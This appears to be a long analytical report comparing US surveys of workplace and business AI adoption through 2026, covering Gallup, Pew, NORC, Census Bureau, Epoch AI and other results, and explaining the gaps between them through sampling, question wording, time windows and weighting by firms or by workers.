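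How high AI use can rise nationally depends more on jobs that can't be done remotely, which employ about 60% of workers. In November, 32% of these workers used AI. If that figure had not changed by August 2026, total use in remote-capable jobs would have had to rise from 66% to about 85% for the overall figure to reach 53%. That is unlikely, because it would be higher than use in the technology industry in late 2025. Use has probably kept growing in jobs that can't be done remotely as well.

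### Signs of slower growth in 2026

Total use rose by four points in the quarter to February 2026, by two in the quarter to May and by one in the quarter to August. Neither of the last two gains clearly exceeds sampling error on its own, but chance would not easily explain a combined rise of three points in six months, so total use was still growing.

It is harder to tell whether growth slowed. Workplace AI use rose five points in the six months before February and three points in the six months after. If the survey waves were separate samples, the margin of error for the difference between those increases is about ±2.3 points, wider than for either increase alone, so the two-point difference could be chance.

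Comparing the same quarter in two years gives stronger evidence of a slowdown. Total use rose by five points between the second and third quarters of 2025 and by only one point between the same quarters of 2026. The four-point difference is about twice its margin of error, but the comparison is between the fastest quarter in the series and one of the two slowest. Choosing the most extreme quarters tends to produce a large difference.

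The shrinking number of non-users explains little of this contrast. In the summer of 2025, 60% of employees were not counted as AI users, and total use grew by 5 points, a net gain of about one in 12 of those employees. A year later, 48% were not counted as users, and total use grew by 1 point, a net gain of about one in 48.

Frequent use has slowed a little too. It rose by seven points between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, then by four over the next two quarters. The slowdown shows up at different levels of seniority, as Gallup's figures by job level allow us to calculate:

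| Group | Change in frequent use, second to fourth quarter of 2025 | Change in frequent use, fourth quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | +11 points | +7 points |
| Individual contributors | +7 points | +3 points |
| All employees | +7 points | +4 points |

Total use rose by six points in both periods. On this comparison, growth in frequent use slowed after the fourth quarter but growth in total use did not, the opposite of what Gallup's report might have led readers to expect. Daily use has grown more steadily, rising three points in the six months to February and another three in the six months to August.

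Survey results for late 2025 differ. According to Allen, AI use at work grew faster in the Real-Time Population Survey in the quarter to November 2025 than in any earlier quarter. Bick and colleagues then recorded smaller gains of 2.7 and 1.8 points in the two quarters to May 2026, which suggests that growth slowed in 2026.

Only one of the three series shows a decrease, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks them all. That series comes from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, whose 2026 paper, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, puts use among workers in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of 2025. Their earlier figure for that spring was 43.2%, as quoted by the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025).

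### What a real plateau would look like

A plateau in total use would have to last about a year before Gallup's data could show it clearly. If total use grew by one point a quarter, each increase would be within the margin of error and could look like no change. After four quarters, the four-point gain would be easy to see. Total use was 53% in August 2026, so a result between 52% and 54% in August 2027 would be good evidence that it had levelled off, especially if the surveys in between gave similar results.

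Frequent and daily use would show whether only the share of workers using AI had leveled off. Suppose total use were still 53% in August 2027 but daily use had risen from 16% to 20%. Almost 38% of users would then use AI every day, up from 30%, and AI would have a larger place in people's work even though the share using it hadn't grown. If total, frequent and daily use all stayed the same for a year, that would suggest that how often people use AI had leveled off too.

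The share of employees who say they never use AI, which was 49% in November 2025, would be another check. Total use excludes people who try AI once or twice a year, so it could stay flat while more people began to experiment. In a full plateau, the "never" share would also stop falling.

Results by type of job would help explain a plateau. If use levelled off in desk jobs but kept rising in other jobs, the national figure could still grow for years. If use levelled off in both groups, but at very different rates of use, that would support Kemp's suggestion that differences between jobs limit adoption.

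Gallup could learn more by following the same panel members from one wave to the next. Total use would be flat if hardly anyone started or stopped using AI, but also if many people started and just as many stopped. In the first case, most people who wanted to use AI would probably already be using it. In the second, employers would have more reason to ask why people were stopping.

Reported use could also level off while actual use kept growing if employees stopped thinking of the tools built into their email or spreadsheets as AI. A flat result in Gallup's survey would be more convincing if records from widely used workplace software showed the same pattern.

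## Why do other surveys of workers give different figures?

The figures differ mostly because the surveys ask different questions of different people. Gallup's figure of 12% daily use at work in November 2025 has good support. The academic Real-Time Population Survey also found 12% that month, although it counted only generative AI. But NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organization at the University of Chicago, gives 23% for the same month. Known differences in method don't fully explain that gap. Many other widely quoted figures measure something else, such as AI use at home or how much of their work people do with AI.

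Early estimates varied even more. Allen cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024.

The table compares Gallup's results with results from those two surveys and from others by Pew Research Center, the Census Bureau, the research group Epoch AI (with the polling company Ipsos), and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association.

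| Survey | Date | People asked | Sample | Subject of the question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | November 2025 | Employees aged 18 and over | Random | How often they use AI in their role | Usual habit | 12% daily, 26% at least a few times a week, 46% at least a few times a year |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Opt-in | Whether and how often they use generative AI for their job | Usual habit and last week | 41% use it, 35% used it last week, 12% used it every workday |
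| NORC | November 2025 | Workers aged 18 and over | Random | How often they use AI at their workplace | Usual habit | 23% daily, 37% at least weekly, 55% at all |
| Pew Research Center | September 2025 | Workers aged 18 and over | Random | How much of their work they do with AI | Usual habit | 21% at least some |
| Census Bureau | June 2025 | All adults | Random | Whether anyone in the household has used AI | Past two months | 57% for any purpose, 21% for work projects |
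| Epoch AI and Ipsos | March and August 2026 | All adults | Random | On how many days they used AI | Past week | 8% on at least six days in March, 19% in August |
| CCIA | Published November 2025 and November 2026 | All adults | Opt-in | Use of generative AI for any purpose | Usual habit | 17% daily in 2025, 30% in 2026 |

### The closest match

The Real-Time Population Survey, which has tracked generative AI since August 2024, is the closest to Gallup's in timing and subject. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home*, it follows the timing and structure of the Current Population Survey and asks the same core questions, so the researchers can check their employment figures against the official ones. Its respondents come from online panels that people choose to join. About 3,500 workers take part in each wave, compared with more than 22,000 in Gallup's.

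Employed respondents answer yes or no to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who say yes has been lower than Gallup's share of total users in every quarter since spring 2025. The figures up to May 2026 come from Bick and colleagues, and the August 2026 figure comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

| Wave | Gallup, total users | Real-Time Population Survey, use for work | Gap in points |
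|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 35.1% | 5 |
| August 2025 | 45% | 37.4% | 8 |
| November 2025 | 46% | 40.7% | 5 |
| February 2026 | 50% | 43.4% | 7 |
| May 2026 | 52% | 45.2% | 7 |
| August 2026 | 53% | 40.5% | 12 to 13 |

The gap stayed between five and eight points until May 2026. It then widened because the academic survey's figure fell by almost five points while Gallup's rose by one.

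Sampling error doesn't easily explain that fall. With 3,500 workers per wave and a design effect of 2, similar to Gallup's, the margin of error for a change between two waves would be about ±3.3 points. Summer holidays don't explain it well either, since use rose between the spring and August of 2025. The estimated share of work hours spent using generative AI also fell, from 6.3% to 5.3%.

Even so, the drop may not mean that a tenth of the workers who used generative AI had stopped. Use for any purpose fell only slightly, from 62% of adults to 60.8%. An opt-in sample can also change in ways that the usual margin of error doesn't cover, for example if a panel company recruits from different websites. The series fell once before, from 33.3% in August 2024 to 31.0% that November, and had passed its earlier level by the following spring. The August 2026 figure was still three points higher than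 a year earlier.

### Weekly and daily use

The Real-Time Population Survey also asks about use in the previous week, which provides the closest equivalents to Gallup's frequent and daily users. Allen reports that 35.2% of workers in November 2025 had used generative AI for their job at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every workday. By May 2026, the share who had used it in the previous week had risen to 39.2%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

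The 35.2% is nine points higher than Gallup's 26% for frequent users, but the academic survey counts anyone who used AI at least once in the week, while Gallup's frequent users say they use it a few times a week or more. Gallup would class an employee who uses AI three times a month as an occasional user. If those three uses fall at random, that employee has a slightly better than even chance of having used AI in any given week.

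In Gallup's November 2025 wave, 20% of employees were occasional users. If a little under half of them had used AI in the previous week, Gallup's sample would also have given a weekly figure of about 35%. That is plausible if most occasional users use AI a few times a month rather than a few times a year. The nine-point gap could therefore come entirely from the time window.

Both surveys put daily use at 12%, but their wording differs in ways that could cancel out. The academic survey leaves out some kinds of AI, which should lower its figure. It also asks about workdays, which should raise the figure because part-time employees who use AI whenever they work clearly count.

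A third survey implies a similar figure. Allen cites a finding by Hartley and colleagues that 33% of workers who used generative AI in December 2025 used it daily. The researchers put use among all workers in the mid-to-high 30% range, so roughly 12% of all workers would have used it daily.

The two surveys used to differ more. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the main paper on the Real-Time Population Survey's AI results, reports that in late 2024 10% of workers used generative AI every workday and another 17% used it on some workdays. Gallup found 4% daily use in the spring of 2024 and 8% in the spring of 2025. Gallup's figure started lower and rose faster, and the match at 12% may be partly luck.

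### Hours of use and time saved

Questions about whether people use AI daily or used it last week don't measure how much of a working day involves AI. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers who used generative AI in the previous week how many workdays they used it and for roughly how long. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2% of work hours.

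Both percentages cover all workers, with people who didn't use AI counted as zero. Dividing them by the share who had used it in the previous week gives an average for users:

hours with AI: 6.3% ÷ 39.2% = 16% of a user's work hours

time saved: 2.2% ÷ 39.2% = 5.6% of a user's work hours

In a 40-hour week, that would be about 6.4 hours of use and 2.2 hours saved, assuming users work as many hours as other people. Each hour of use would save about 20 minutes.

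The time workers spend using generative AI and the time it saves them have grown more slowly than headlines about adoption might suggest. The FRED Blog reports that in 2024 workers spent 4.1% of their hours using generative AI and saved 1.6%. In the latest figures, for August 2026, they spent 5.3% and saved 2.1%.

The late-2024 results put the share of work hours spent using AI between 1% and 7%, a wide range that probably reflects the broad answer options. Answers on time saved are also imprecise because respondents choose from ranges that run from less than one additional hour to more than four, as Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

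*New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham 2026) reports that workers who use AI say it saves them about six hours a week, nearly three times the 2.2 hours calculated above. With 47% of workers using AI on the job, that would average about 2.8 hours a week per worker across the whole workforce, or 7% of a 40-hour week.

Part of the difference could come from the top answer option in the academic survey. A worker who saves ten hours can only choose "more than 4", so the average depends on what number the researchers assign to that answer. If CCIA let people give an exact number, a few with very large savings would raise its average more. CCIA also represents technology companies and uses its results to argue for AI's economic value, which is a reason to want a second source for such a large estimate. Northeastern University's summer 2026 survey can't settle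 the matter, because it only shows that the average saving was at least 2.4% of a 40-hour week.

### Rare use and substantial use

Surveys set very different thresholds for counting someone as an AI user. Gallup's total includes employees who use AI only a few times a year. Some of them would probably answer no if asked simply whether they use generative AI for their job.

The academic survey's results fit this explanation. Of the workers who said yes in November 2025, 86% had used generative AI in the previous week, so it seems that few infrequent users said yes. If a quarter of Gallup's occasional users would have said no to the simpler question, that alone would explain the five-point gap between 46% and 41%. In the Northeastern survey, 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month, almost the same as the academic survey's 45.2% for May 2026 and seven or eight points below Gallup's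 totals for that summer.

Pew Research Center sets a much higher threshold. Its widely quoted figure is the share of workers who say they do at least some of their work with AI, which rose from 16% in October 2024 to 21% in September 2025. The share who do "some" of their work with AI rose from 14% to 19%, while the share who do all or most of it with AI stayed at 2%.

Gallup's total for August 2025 was 45%, more than twice Pew's figure for the following month. The detailed answers in Pew Research Center (2025) show why. Pew first asked workers whether they had heard or read about AI in the workplace, and put the main question only to the 89% who had heard at least a little. They answered as follows:

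| How much of their work they do with AI | Share of workers asked |
|---|---|
| All or most | 2% |
| Some | 21% |
| Not much | 31% |
| None | 43% |
| Not sure | 3% |

Counting the workers who answered "not much" as AI users raises Pew's figure to 54% of those who answered the question, or about 48% of all workers, which is close to Gallup's 45%. The 24-point gap between the two headline figures arises almost entirely because Pew's headline figure leaves this group out. Some people who chose "not much" may have meant practically none, but many probably use AI for small tasks.

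Pew's 21% and the 23% of employees who were frequent users in Gallup's August 2025 wave are different groups, though the figures happen to be close. One of Gallup's daily users who asks a chatbot only quick questions could reasonably tell Pew that AI does "not much" of their work, while a consultant who uses AI for two large reports a year might answer "some".

### Any AI or only generative AI

Gallup asks about artificial intelligence of any kind, which should make its figure higher than those from surveys that ask only about generative AI. For example, Gallup could count a warehouse worker whose software uses AI to plan the fastest route between shelves, but a survey of generative AI use would not.

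The effect on workers' answers is probably small. Workers who rarely use AI may be enough to explain the usual gap of five to eight points between Gallup's total and the academic survey's figure. In professional services, manufacturing and retail, the two surveys' figures were within about two points of each other in late 2025, which would be unlikely if many workers counted other kinds of AI. An exact estimate would require a survey that asked the same workers both questions.

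The definition of AI seems to matter more when executives answer. In a November 2025 survey that Allen describes, firms that had adopted some form of AI employed about 78% of the labor force, while firms that used large language models employed 54%. An executive may know that the company uses AI to detect fraud or forecast sales even if many employees never notice it.

Some surveys define AI more narrowly than "generative AI". Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that respondents first read a definition of "AI service" as a consumer-facing generative AI product such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. Andrea Tanzi, the banker who uses Bank of America's internal chatbot every day, would be a daily user in Gallup's survey but might not count that chatbot in Epoch AI's.

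### Use outside work and people without jobs

Unlike Gallup's survey, surveys of all adults count AI use at home, which raises their figures. They also include people without jobs, which lowers their figures because those people can't use AI at work.

Surveys that count AI use outside work give much higher figures. In the Real-Time Population Survey for May 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI for some purpose, while 45% of workers used it for their jobs. Among workers alone, the gap is probably a little larger than 17 points, because the 62% includes people without jobs, who seem less likely to use AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, 67% of employed respondents said someone in their household had used AI, compared with 44% of unemployed respondents, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

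Including people without jobs lowers the percentage. Gallup's 12% represents about 18 million employees, who make up about 7% of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States.

In its November 2025 report, CCIA put daily use of generative AI at 17% of all adults, up from 12% eight months earlier (Wagener, *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*). Gallup's 12% is a share of workers only and would amount to about 7% of all adults, less than half of CCIA's figure. The other ten points or so must come mainly from people who use AI every day outside work, and from differences between the surveys.

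Wagener also reports that about two in five adults use generative AI for work, but this figure makes more sense as a share of workers than of all adults. Two in five adults would be more than 100 million people. CCIA's own estimate a year later was about 75 million, even though Wham reports that the share of workers who use AI on the job had risen from 31% in March 2025 to 47%.

The Census Bureau's survey differs because it asked about households. In June 2025, 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts describes this as 57% of Americans having used AI, but a retired teacher who had never used it would count if their spouse had.

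The same survey found that 20.9% of adults lived in a household where someone had used AI as an assistant for work projects. Gallup's figure for that quarter was 40% of employees, which is about 23% of all adults, so the two results are close. However, errors in opposite directions may be offsetting each other. Asking about a whole household includes other people's use, while "work projects" may leave out someone who only looks up facts for their job.

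### What "daily" means

Two surveys of all adults in early 2026 show how much the wording of a question about daily use can affect the result. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* reports that 24% of adults used chatbots every day, including 16% who used them several times a day. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 2,021 adults less than two weeks later. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that 8% of adults in that survey had used AI on at least six days of the past week.

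Pew's figure was three times as high, even though both surveys used random samples, covered all adults and included use for any purpose. Sampling error can't explain a 16-point gap, since the margin in the Ipsos survey was at most ±2.2 points. Most of the gap is probably due to how each survey asked about frequency. Someone who uses a chatbot from Monday to Friday might tell Pew "about once a day", but would fall one day short of Epoch AI's threshold. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as part of their daily routine may also find, when counting the days, that they used it on only four.

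Gallup's 12% also relies on workers describing a habit. If they use "daily" as loosely as Pew's respondents seem to, some of them actually use AI on three or four days a week. A large overstatement is less likely because the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks about one specific week, also found that 12% used AI every workday. Work also follows a regular schedule, so "daily" should be closer to "every workday" than to "at least six days out of seven".

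### Age limits and self-employment

The Real-Time Population Survey leaves out people aged 65 and over, which should raise its figure slightly because older workers use AI less. The exclusion therefore can't explain why its figure is lower than Gallup's. People 65 and over make up only about 7% of workers, so if they are half as likely to use AI as younger workers, excluding them from Gallup's survey would raise its figure from 46% to just under 48%.

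Age matters more in surveys of all adults, since more than a fifth of adults are 65 or older. In Pew Research Center's survey, 7% of that group used chatbots daily, compared with 34% of people aged 30 to 49. Without the oldest group, Pew's overall figure of 24% would be about 29%, so age alone would put it about five points below a survey that stops at 64.

The academic survey also includes self-employed people, whom Gallup appears to leave out, but this probably matters little too. About 6% of workers run their own unincorporated business. Even if their rate of AI use were 20 points higher than employees', including them would raise the overall figure by only about one point.

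### Random or opt-in samples

The opt-in Real-Time Population Survey gives the same figure for daily AI use as Gallup's random sample and a lower figure for any use. The surveys here therefore don't show opt-in samples overstating AI use, which might be expected because people who join online panels to answer surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than the average adult.

Among all adults, the opt-in survey again gave a lower figure than the random samples. CCIA reported in November 2025 that 17% used generative AI daily for any purpose, based on an opt-in online survey by the polling company Morning Consult. That same month, NORC surveyed a randomly sampled panel and found that 21% used AI daily in their personal lives alone. Pew's random sample gave 24% three months later.

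These comparisons show that a random sample doesn't guarantee a lower or more consistent result. NORC, Pew, Epoch AI and Gallup all use random samples, and their results for daily use are among the furthest apart. The comparisons don't rule out bias from opt-in sampling, because the questions differ too. A sample that includes too many AI users could still give a low figure if its question sets a high threshold.

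### The gaps that remain

The clearest unexplained difference is between NORC's survey and Gallup's. NORC interviewed 1,090 adults on 7 to 9 November 2025, within Gallup's field dates, and asked how often they used AI at their workplace. It probably put the question only to workers, since 37% of people aged 60 and over reported using AI there, which would be very high if retired people were included. The answers divide quite differently from Gallup's:

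| Gallup's answers | Share | NORC's answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% | Daily | 23% |
| A few times a week | 14% | Weekly | 14% |
| Less often | 25% | Occasionally | 18% |
| Never | 49% | Never | 45% |

The shares of workers who never use AI differ by only four points between Gallup and NORC, about what sampling error could produce in a survey of NORC's size. The results differ mainly in how often users use it. The answer options may explain part of this. Gallup offers seven and NORC only four, so a worker who uses AI four days a week fits "a few times a week" in Gallup's survey but has to choose between "daily" and "weekly" in NORC's, and some would choose "daily".

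But that would explain the whole gap only if about four in five of the people who told Gallup "a few times a week" would have chosen "daily" in NORC's survey, which seems too many. A fluke in one NORC sample doesn't explain the gap either, because NORC's daily figures were about twice Gallup's throughout 2025: 15% against 8% in the spring, 22% against 10% in August, and 23% against 12% in November. Two other surveys also point to about 12%, so NORC's result looks like the outlier, but the reason is unclear.

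The surveys also show different trends. Hartley and colleagues' estimate fell between the spring and the end of 2025, while the Real-Time Population Survey's rose by more than five points. Hartley's estimate started about eight points above the other survey's and ended a few points below it. Both surveys ask workers about generative AI, so the distinction between generative and other AI can't explain the different trends. Swings like this are a reason not to rely heavily on a single result from either survey.

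Edelman also reports a rise that is hard to match in other surveys, from 8% of adults in March 2026 to 19% in August. CCIA's daily figure rose from 17% to 30%, but over a full year, and Gallup's figure for daily use at work rose only from 13% in February to 16% in August. Edelman's 11-point increase is far too large to be sampling error. Personal use may have grown faster than use at work, or more people may have gone from using AI five days a week to six, which would raise Edelman's figure without much change in their habits.

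Later waves won't extend that comparison directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI began a monthly survey that changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and made "5 or more days" the highest answer option. Epoch AI warns that such changes may affect how people report their use. Comparing the share using AI on six or more days in August with the share using it on five or more days in October would show an increase even if nobody's habits had changed.

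### Several surveys together

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks results from several surveys in its Adoption Monitor. In its summary of 18 November 2026, the lab concludes that individual adoption is growing but uneven. It reports that AI use at work is rising toward 50% in Gallup's survey and the Real-Time Population Survey, and falling only in the survey by Hartley and colleagues.

The academic survey's August reading weakens that conclusion. Of the three surveys, only Gallup's now has a latest result higher than the one before. Compared with a year earlier, the academic survey still shows growth of three points, but Gallup shows eight. There is therefore fairly good evidence that use at work grew over the year to August 2026, but much weaker evidence of how fast.

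The Adoption Monitor's conclusion about how often people use AI is better supported. Nearly 90% of people who use generative AI, for work or otherwise, use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Results for use at work are similar. In late 2025, daily users made up 26% of all users in Gallup's survey, 29% in the Real-Time Population Survey and 33% in Hartley and colleagues'. NORC's share was much higher, at 42%. Daily users were therefore a minority of AI users in all four surveys, even though the surveys give different figures for how many workers use AI.

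### Which survey suits which question

Of these surveys, Gallup's is the best for estimating the share of employees who use any kind of AI, comparing industries, and tracking changes from quarter to quarter. It has by far the largest sample of workers and the longest record, but it doesn't measure hours of use.

Allen considers the Real-Time Population Survey the best source for the share of the labor force that uses generative AI at work. It is also the most useful of these surveys for hours of use, and its questions about the previous week leave less room for interpretation than Gallup's "daily". The fall in August 2026 is a good reason to average several waves before inferring a trend.

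Pew's question is the most direct measure of how much of people's work involves AI, but its 21% is not the share of workers who use AI at all. Gallup's total is more useful to an employer who wants to know how many staff might need training on AI, because an employee who rarely uses AI can still paste confidential data into a chatbot.

Epoch AI's monthly survey is well suited to measuring adults' AI use across work and home, because it asks about a specific seven days and explains what counts as AI. CCIA's surveys go back further, to October 2024, and can show growth over two years. The Census Bureau's household question is the least suited to counting users, because when one person in a home uses AI, everyone else there can be counted as a user too.

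## How many employers have adopted AI?

About a quarter of US businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026, according to the Census Bureau, but those businesses employ a much larger share of the workforce. In Gallup's August 2026 wave, 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, up from 38% in late 2025. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the labor force already worked at firms that used AI in November 2025. These estimates differ partly because some count firms and others count workers. The remaining difference comes from how each survey defines AI use and who answers for the firm.

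### What employees say about their employer

Gallup asks employees whether their organization has integrated AI tools to improve productivity, efficiency and quality. Kemp reports that in late 2025, 38% said yes, 41% said no and 21% said they didn't know.

| Wave | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 33% | 67% | Not offered |
| May 2025 | 44% | 56% | Not offered |
| August 2025 | 37% | 40% | 23% |
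| November 2025 | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| February 2026 | 41% | – | About 20% |
| May 2026 | 47% | – | About 20% |
| August 2026 | 49% | – | – |

Gallup changed the answer options in the summer of 2025, so the drop from 44% to 37% that summer doesn't mean that employers gave up AI. Until May, employees had to answer yes or no, so those who didn't know had to guess. In August, Gallup added "don't know," and 23% chose it. Gallup therefore warns against comparing results from before and after the change.

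A rough calculation shows that the new "don't know" option could easily account for the drop. "Yes" had risen by 11 points in the year to May 2025, or almost 3 points a quarter, so the old question might have given about 47% in August. The new question would give 37% if 10 of the 23 points for "don't know" came from people who would otherwise have guessed yes.

People far from the decisions are the most likely to be unsure whether their organization has implemented AI. In August 2025, 26% of individual contributors didn't know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders, according to Kemp. Part-time, on-site and front-line employees were also less sure.

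Reported adoption has risen by 12 points since the change, half of that between February and May 2026. Kemp reads the spring increase as real growth and not just greater awareness, because the share of employees who didn't know stayed at about one in five. So the six points must have come, on balance, from employees who would earlier have said no. But some of those earlier answers may have been wrong. If a company had used AI since 2025 and only told staff in April, its employees could have moved from "no" to "yes" without any new adoption.

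All these percentages are shares of employees, not organizations. Gallup confuses the two on its own results page, where it correctly reports that 49% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, then refers to "49% of U.S. organizations". A company with 10,000 workers has a thousand times as many people who could be in Gallup's sample as a bakery with 10, so finding the share of organizations requires a survey of organizations.

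### Two surveys of businesses

Allen compares two surveys that do this. They gave very different results at the end of 2025.

| | Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Census Bureau | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta |
| Responses | About 20,000 every two weeks | 1,032 in November 2025 |
| Question | Whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks | Which of seven kinds of AI technology the firm uses |
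| Main figure | Share of firms | Share of firms, weighted by number of employees |
| Result | 18% | 78% for any AI, 54% for language models |

The Census Bureau samples 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels of 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the survey about once every 12 weeks. The survey covers employers in every industry except farming.

The Atlanta Fed surveys senior executives. Its staff recruit them by telephone, check who they are and don't pay them to take part. Yotzov and colleagues, who used the survey to study productivity, consider this a strength because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

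### Counting firms and counting workers

Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. Ten of the small firms and eight of the large ones adopt AI.

share of firms: (10 + 8) ÷ 100 = 18%

share of workers: (10 × 5 + 8 × 500) ÷ (90 × 5 + 10 × 500) = 4,050 ÷ 5,450 = 74%

Both percentages are correct. Most firms are small, and only one in nine small firms has adopted AI, but four in five large firms have, and they employ most of the workers.

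The real economy is similarly lopsided. The table combines Allen's figures for the distribution of firms and workers with Census adoption rates from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The adoption rates are averages over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees at the firm | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 21% to 24%, depending on size |
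| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 28% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 41% |

Fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ over half of all workers and are the most likely to use AI. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is therefore much higher than the share of firms that use it.

From December 2025 to May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That pattern would raise the share of workers at adopting firms faster than the share of firms that adopt AI. It may help explain why Gallup's figure rose by six points that spring while the Census figure rose by about two.

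### What weighting leaves unexplained

Allen thinks the gap between 18% and 78% probably exists mainly because the surveys sample different mixes of firms and count them differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Census researchers, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points of the gap.

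Even the largest firms in the Census survey have adoption rates far below 78%. The Atlanta Fed also publishes a figure that counts each firm in its sample equally, which is still 69%. Large firms make up a much bigger share of its sample than of the economy, and 27% of the firms sampled have at least 250 employees. But applying the Census adoption rates in the table to the same mix of firm sizes would give only about 30%, even though those rates are from almost a year later.

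John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, is more confident that the results can be reconciled. In the Richmond Fed interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), he says that larger firms in AI-intensive industries have adoption rates of 50% to 70% in the Census data, consistent with the executive surveys. But those rates apply to industries such as information, finance and professional services, while the Atlanta Fed aims to represent all industries. The rates would explain the 78% only if the executives who take part come disproportionately from firms that use AI heavily.

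Several other differences probably contribute:

- The Atlanta Fed shows executives a list that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. An executive who wouldn't think of a warehouse robot as AI may tick it on a list.
- The Census question covers only the last two weeks, so a firm that uses AI once a quarter could correctly answer no.
- Whoever fills in the Census form may not know what other departments do. About 10% to 11% of respondents say they don't know whether the business uses AI, and others may wrongly say no.
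- Senior executives may feel pressure to present their firm as up to date.

Both samples have weaknesses. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of businesses answered the Census Bureau's AI supplement, a set of extra questions asked from November 2025 to February 2026, though that still produced about 117,000 responses. The Atlanta Fed's sample is less than a hundredth of that size. Haltiwanger mentions another survey, of about 750 chief financial officers, in which the comparable figure was about 58%.

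Gallup's results also count workers, so they provide an independent check. Its 38% for late 2025 is close to the employment-weighted Census figure of 32%. If everyone who said "don't know" worked for an adopter, Gallup's figure would be 59%. To reach 78%, almost half of the employees who said "no" would also have to be wrong. That is possible for software that employees don't see, such as fraud detection, but it seems unlikely for tools they are meant to use. The 54% for language models is more consistent with Gallup's results, since it would require about three-quarters of those who didn't know to work at adopting firms.

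Allen calls the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and treats the Atlanta Fed's figure of 78% as an upper bound on workers' access to AI tools. Gallup's results support that reading and suggest that actual access is much lower.

### How the question changes the answer

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". On 17 November it began asking about use "in any of its business functions". Reported adoption rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The jump came from the change in wording, because many firms had already been using AI for marketing, administration or finance, which the old question did not clearly cover.

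The St. Louis Fed had reason to expect a large effect. The main European survey asks firms whether they use any of eight AI technologies for any business purpose, and then what they use them for. Only about 21% of European firms with AI use it in production processes, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. On average, AI use for any purpose is five times as common as use in production.

The researchers used this European relationship to estimate how many US firms would report using AI if asked a broader question. In early 2025, 7% of US firms reported using AI in production, which implied that 34% used it for some purpose. The rate under the old question then rose to 10%, which would imply about 45%, but 17% of firms reported using AI when asked the new question.

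The change therefore had a large effect, but a much smaller one than the European data predicted. The St. Louis Fed suggests that one general question misses uses that respondents would remember if they saw a list of technologies. American firms may also have read the old question more broadly than it was worded. A consulting firm produces a service when it writes a report, so many consultancies could already have answered yes, whereas a factory that uses AI to write advertisements is clearly not using it to produce goods. Consistent with this, Allen found that the new wording raised reported adoption by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services.

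This also affects older claims about a slowdown. The Economist almost certainly relied on the narrow question when it estimated in November 2025 that AI use at work had fallen.

### The newest Census figure

The Census Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. Willison reports that, because of an executive order, the bureau now asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. The bureau also replaced its examples of technologies, such as machine learning, with examples of uses, such as data analysis and customer service.

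| Two weeks ending | Wording | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | AI, any business function | 17.3% |
| 3 May 2026 | AI, any business function | 19.5% |
| 23 August 2026 | AI, any business function | 23.2% |
| 4 October 2026 | AI, any business function | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | Super Intelligence | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | Super Intelligence | 25.0% |

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* collects these figures from each survey, and the newest is 25.0%. A later figure may already have replaced it, because the Census Bureau released another round on 3 December, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026).

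The new term had no obvious effect. The 0.4-point fall when it was introduced was smaller than some earlier changes between surveys. Results vary partly because each survey goes to a different panel of businesses. Still, the unfamiliar term could have discouraged some "yes" answers while the more practical examples encouraged others.

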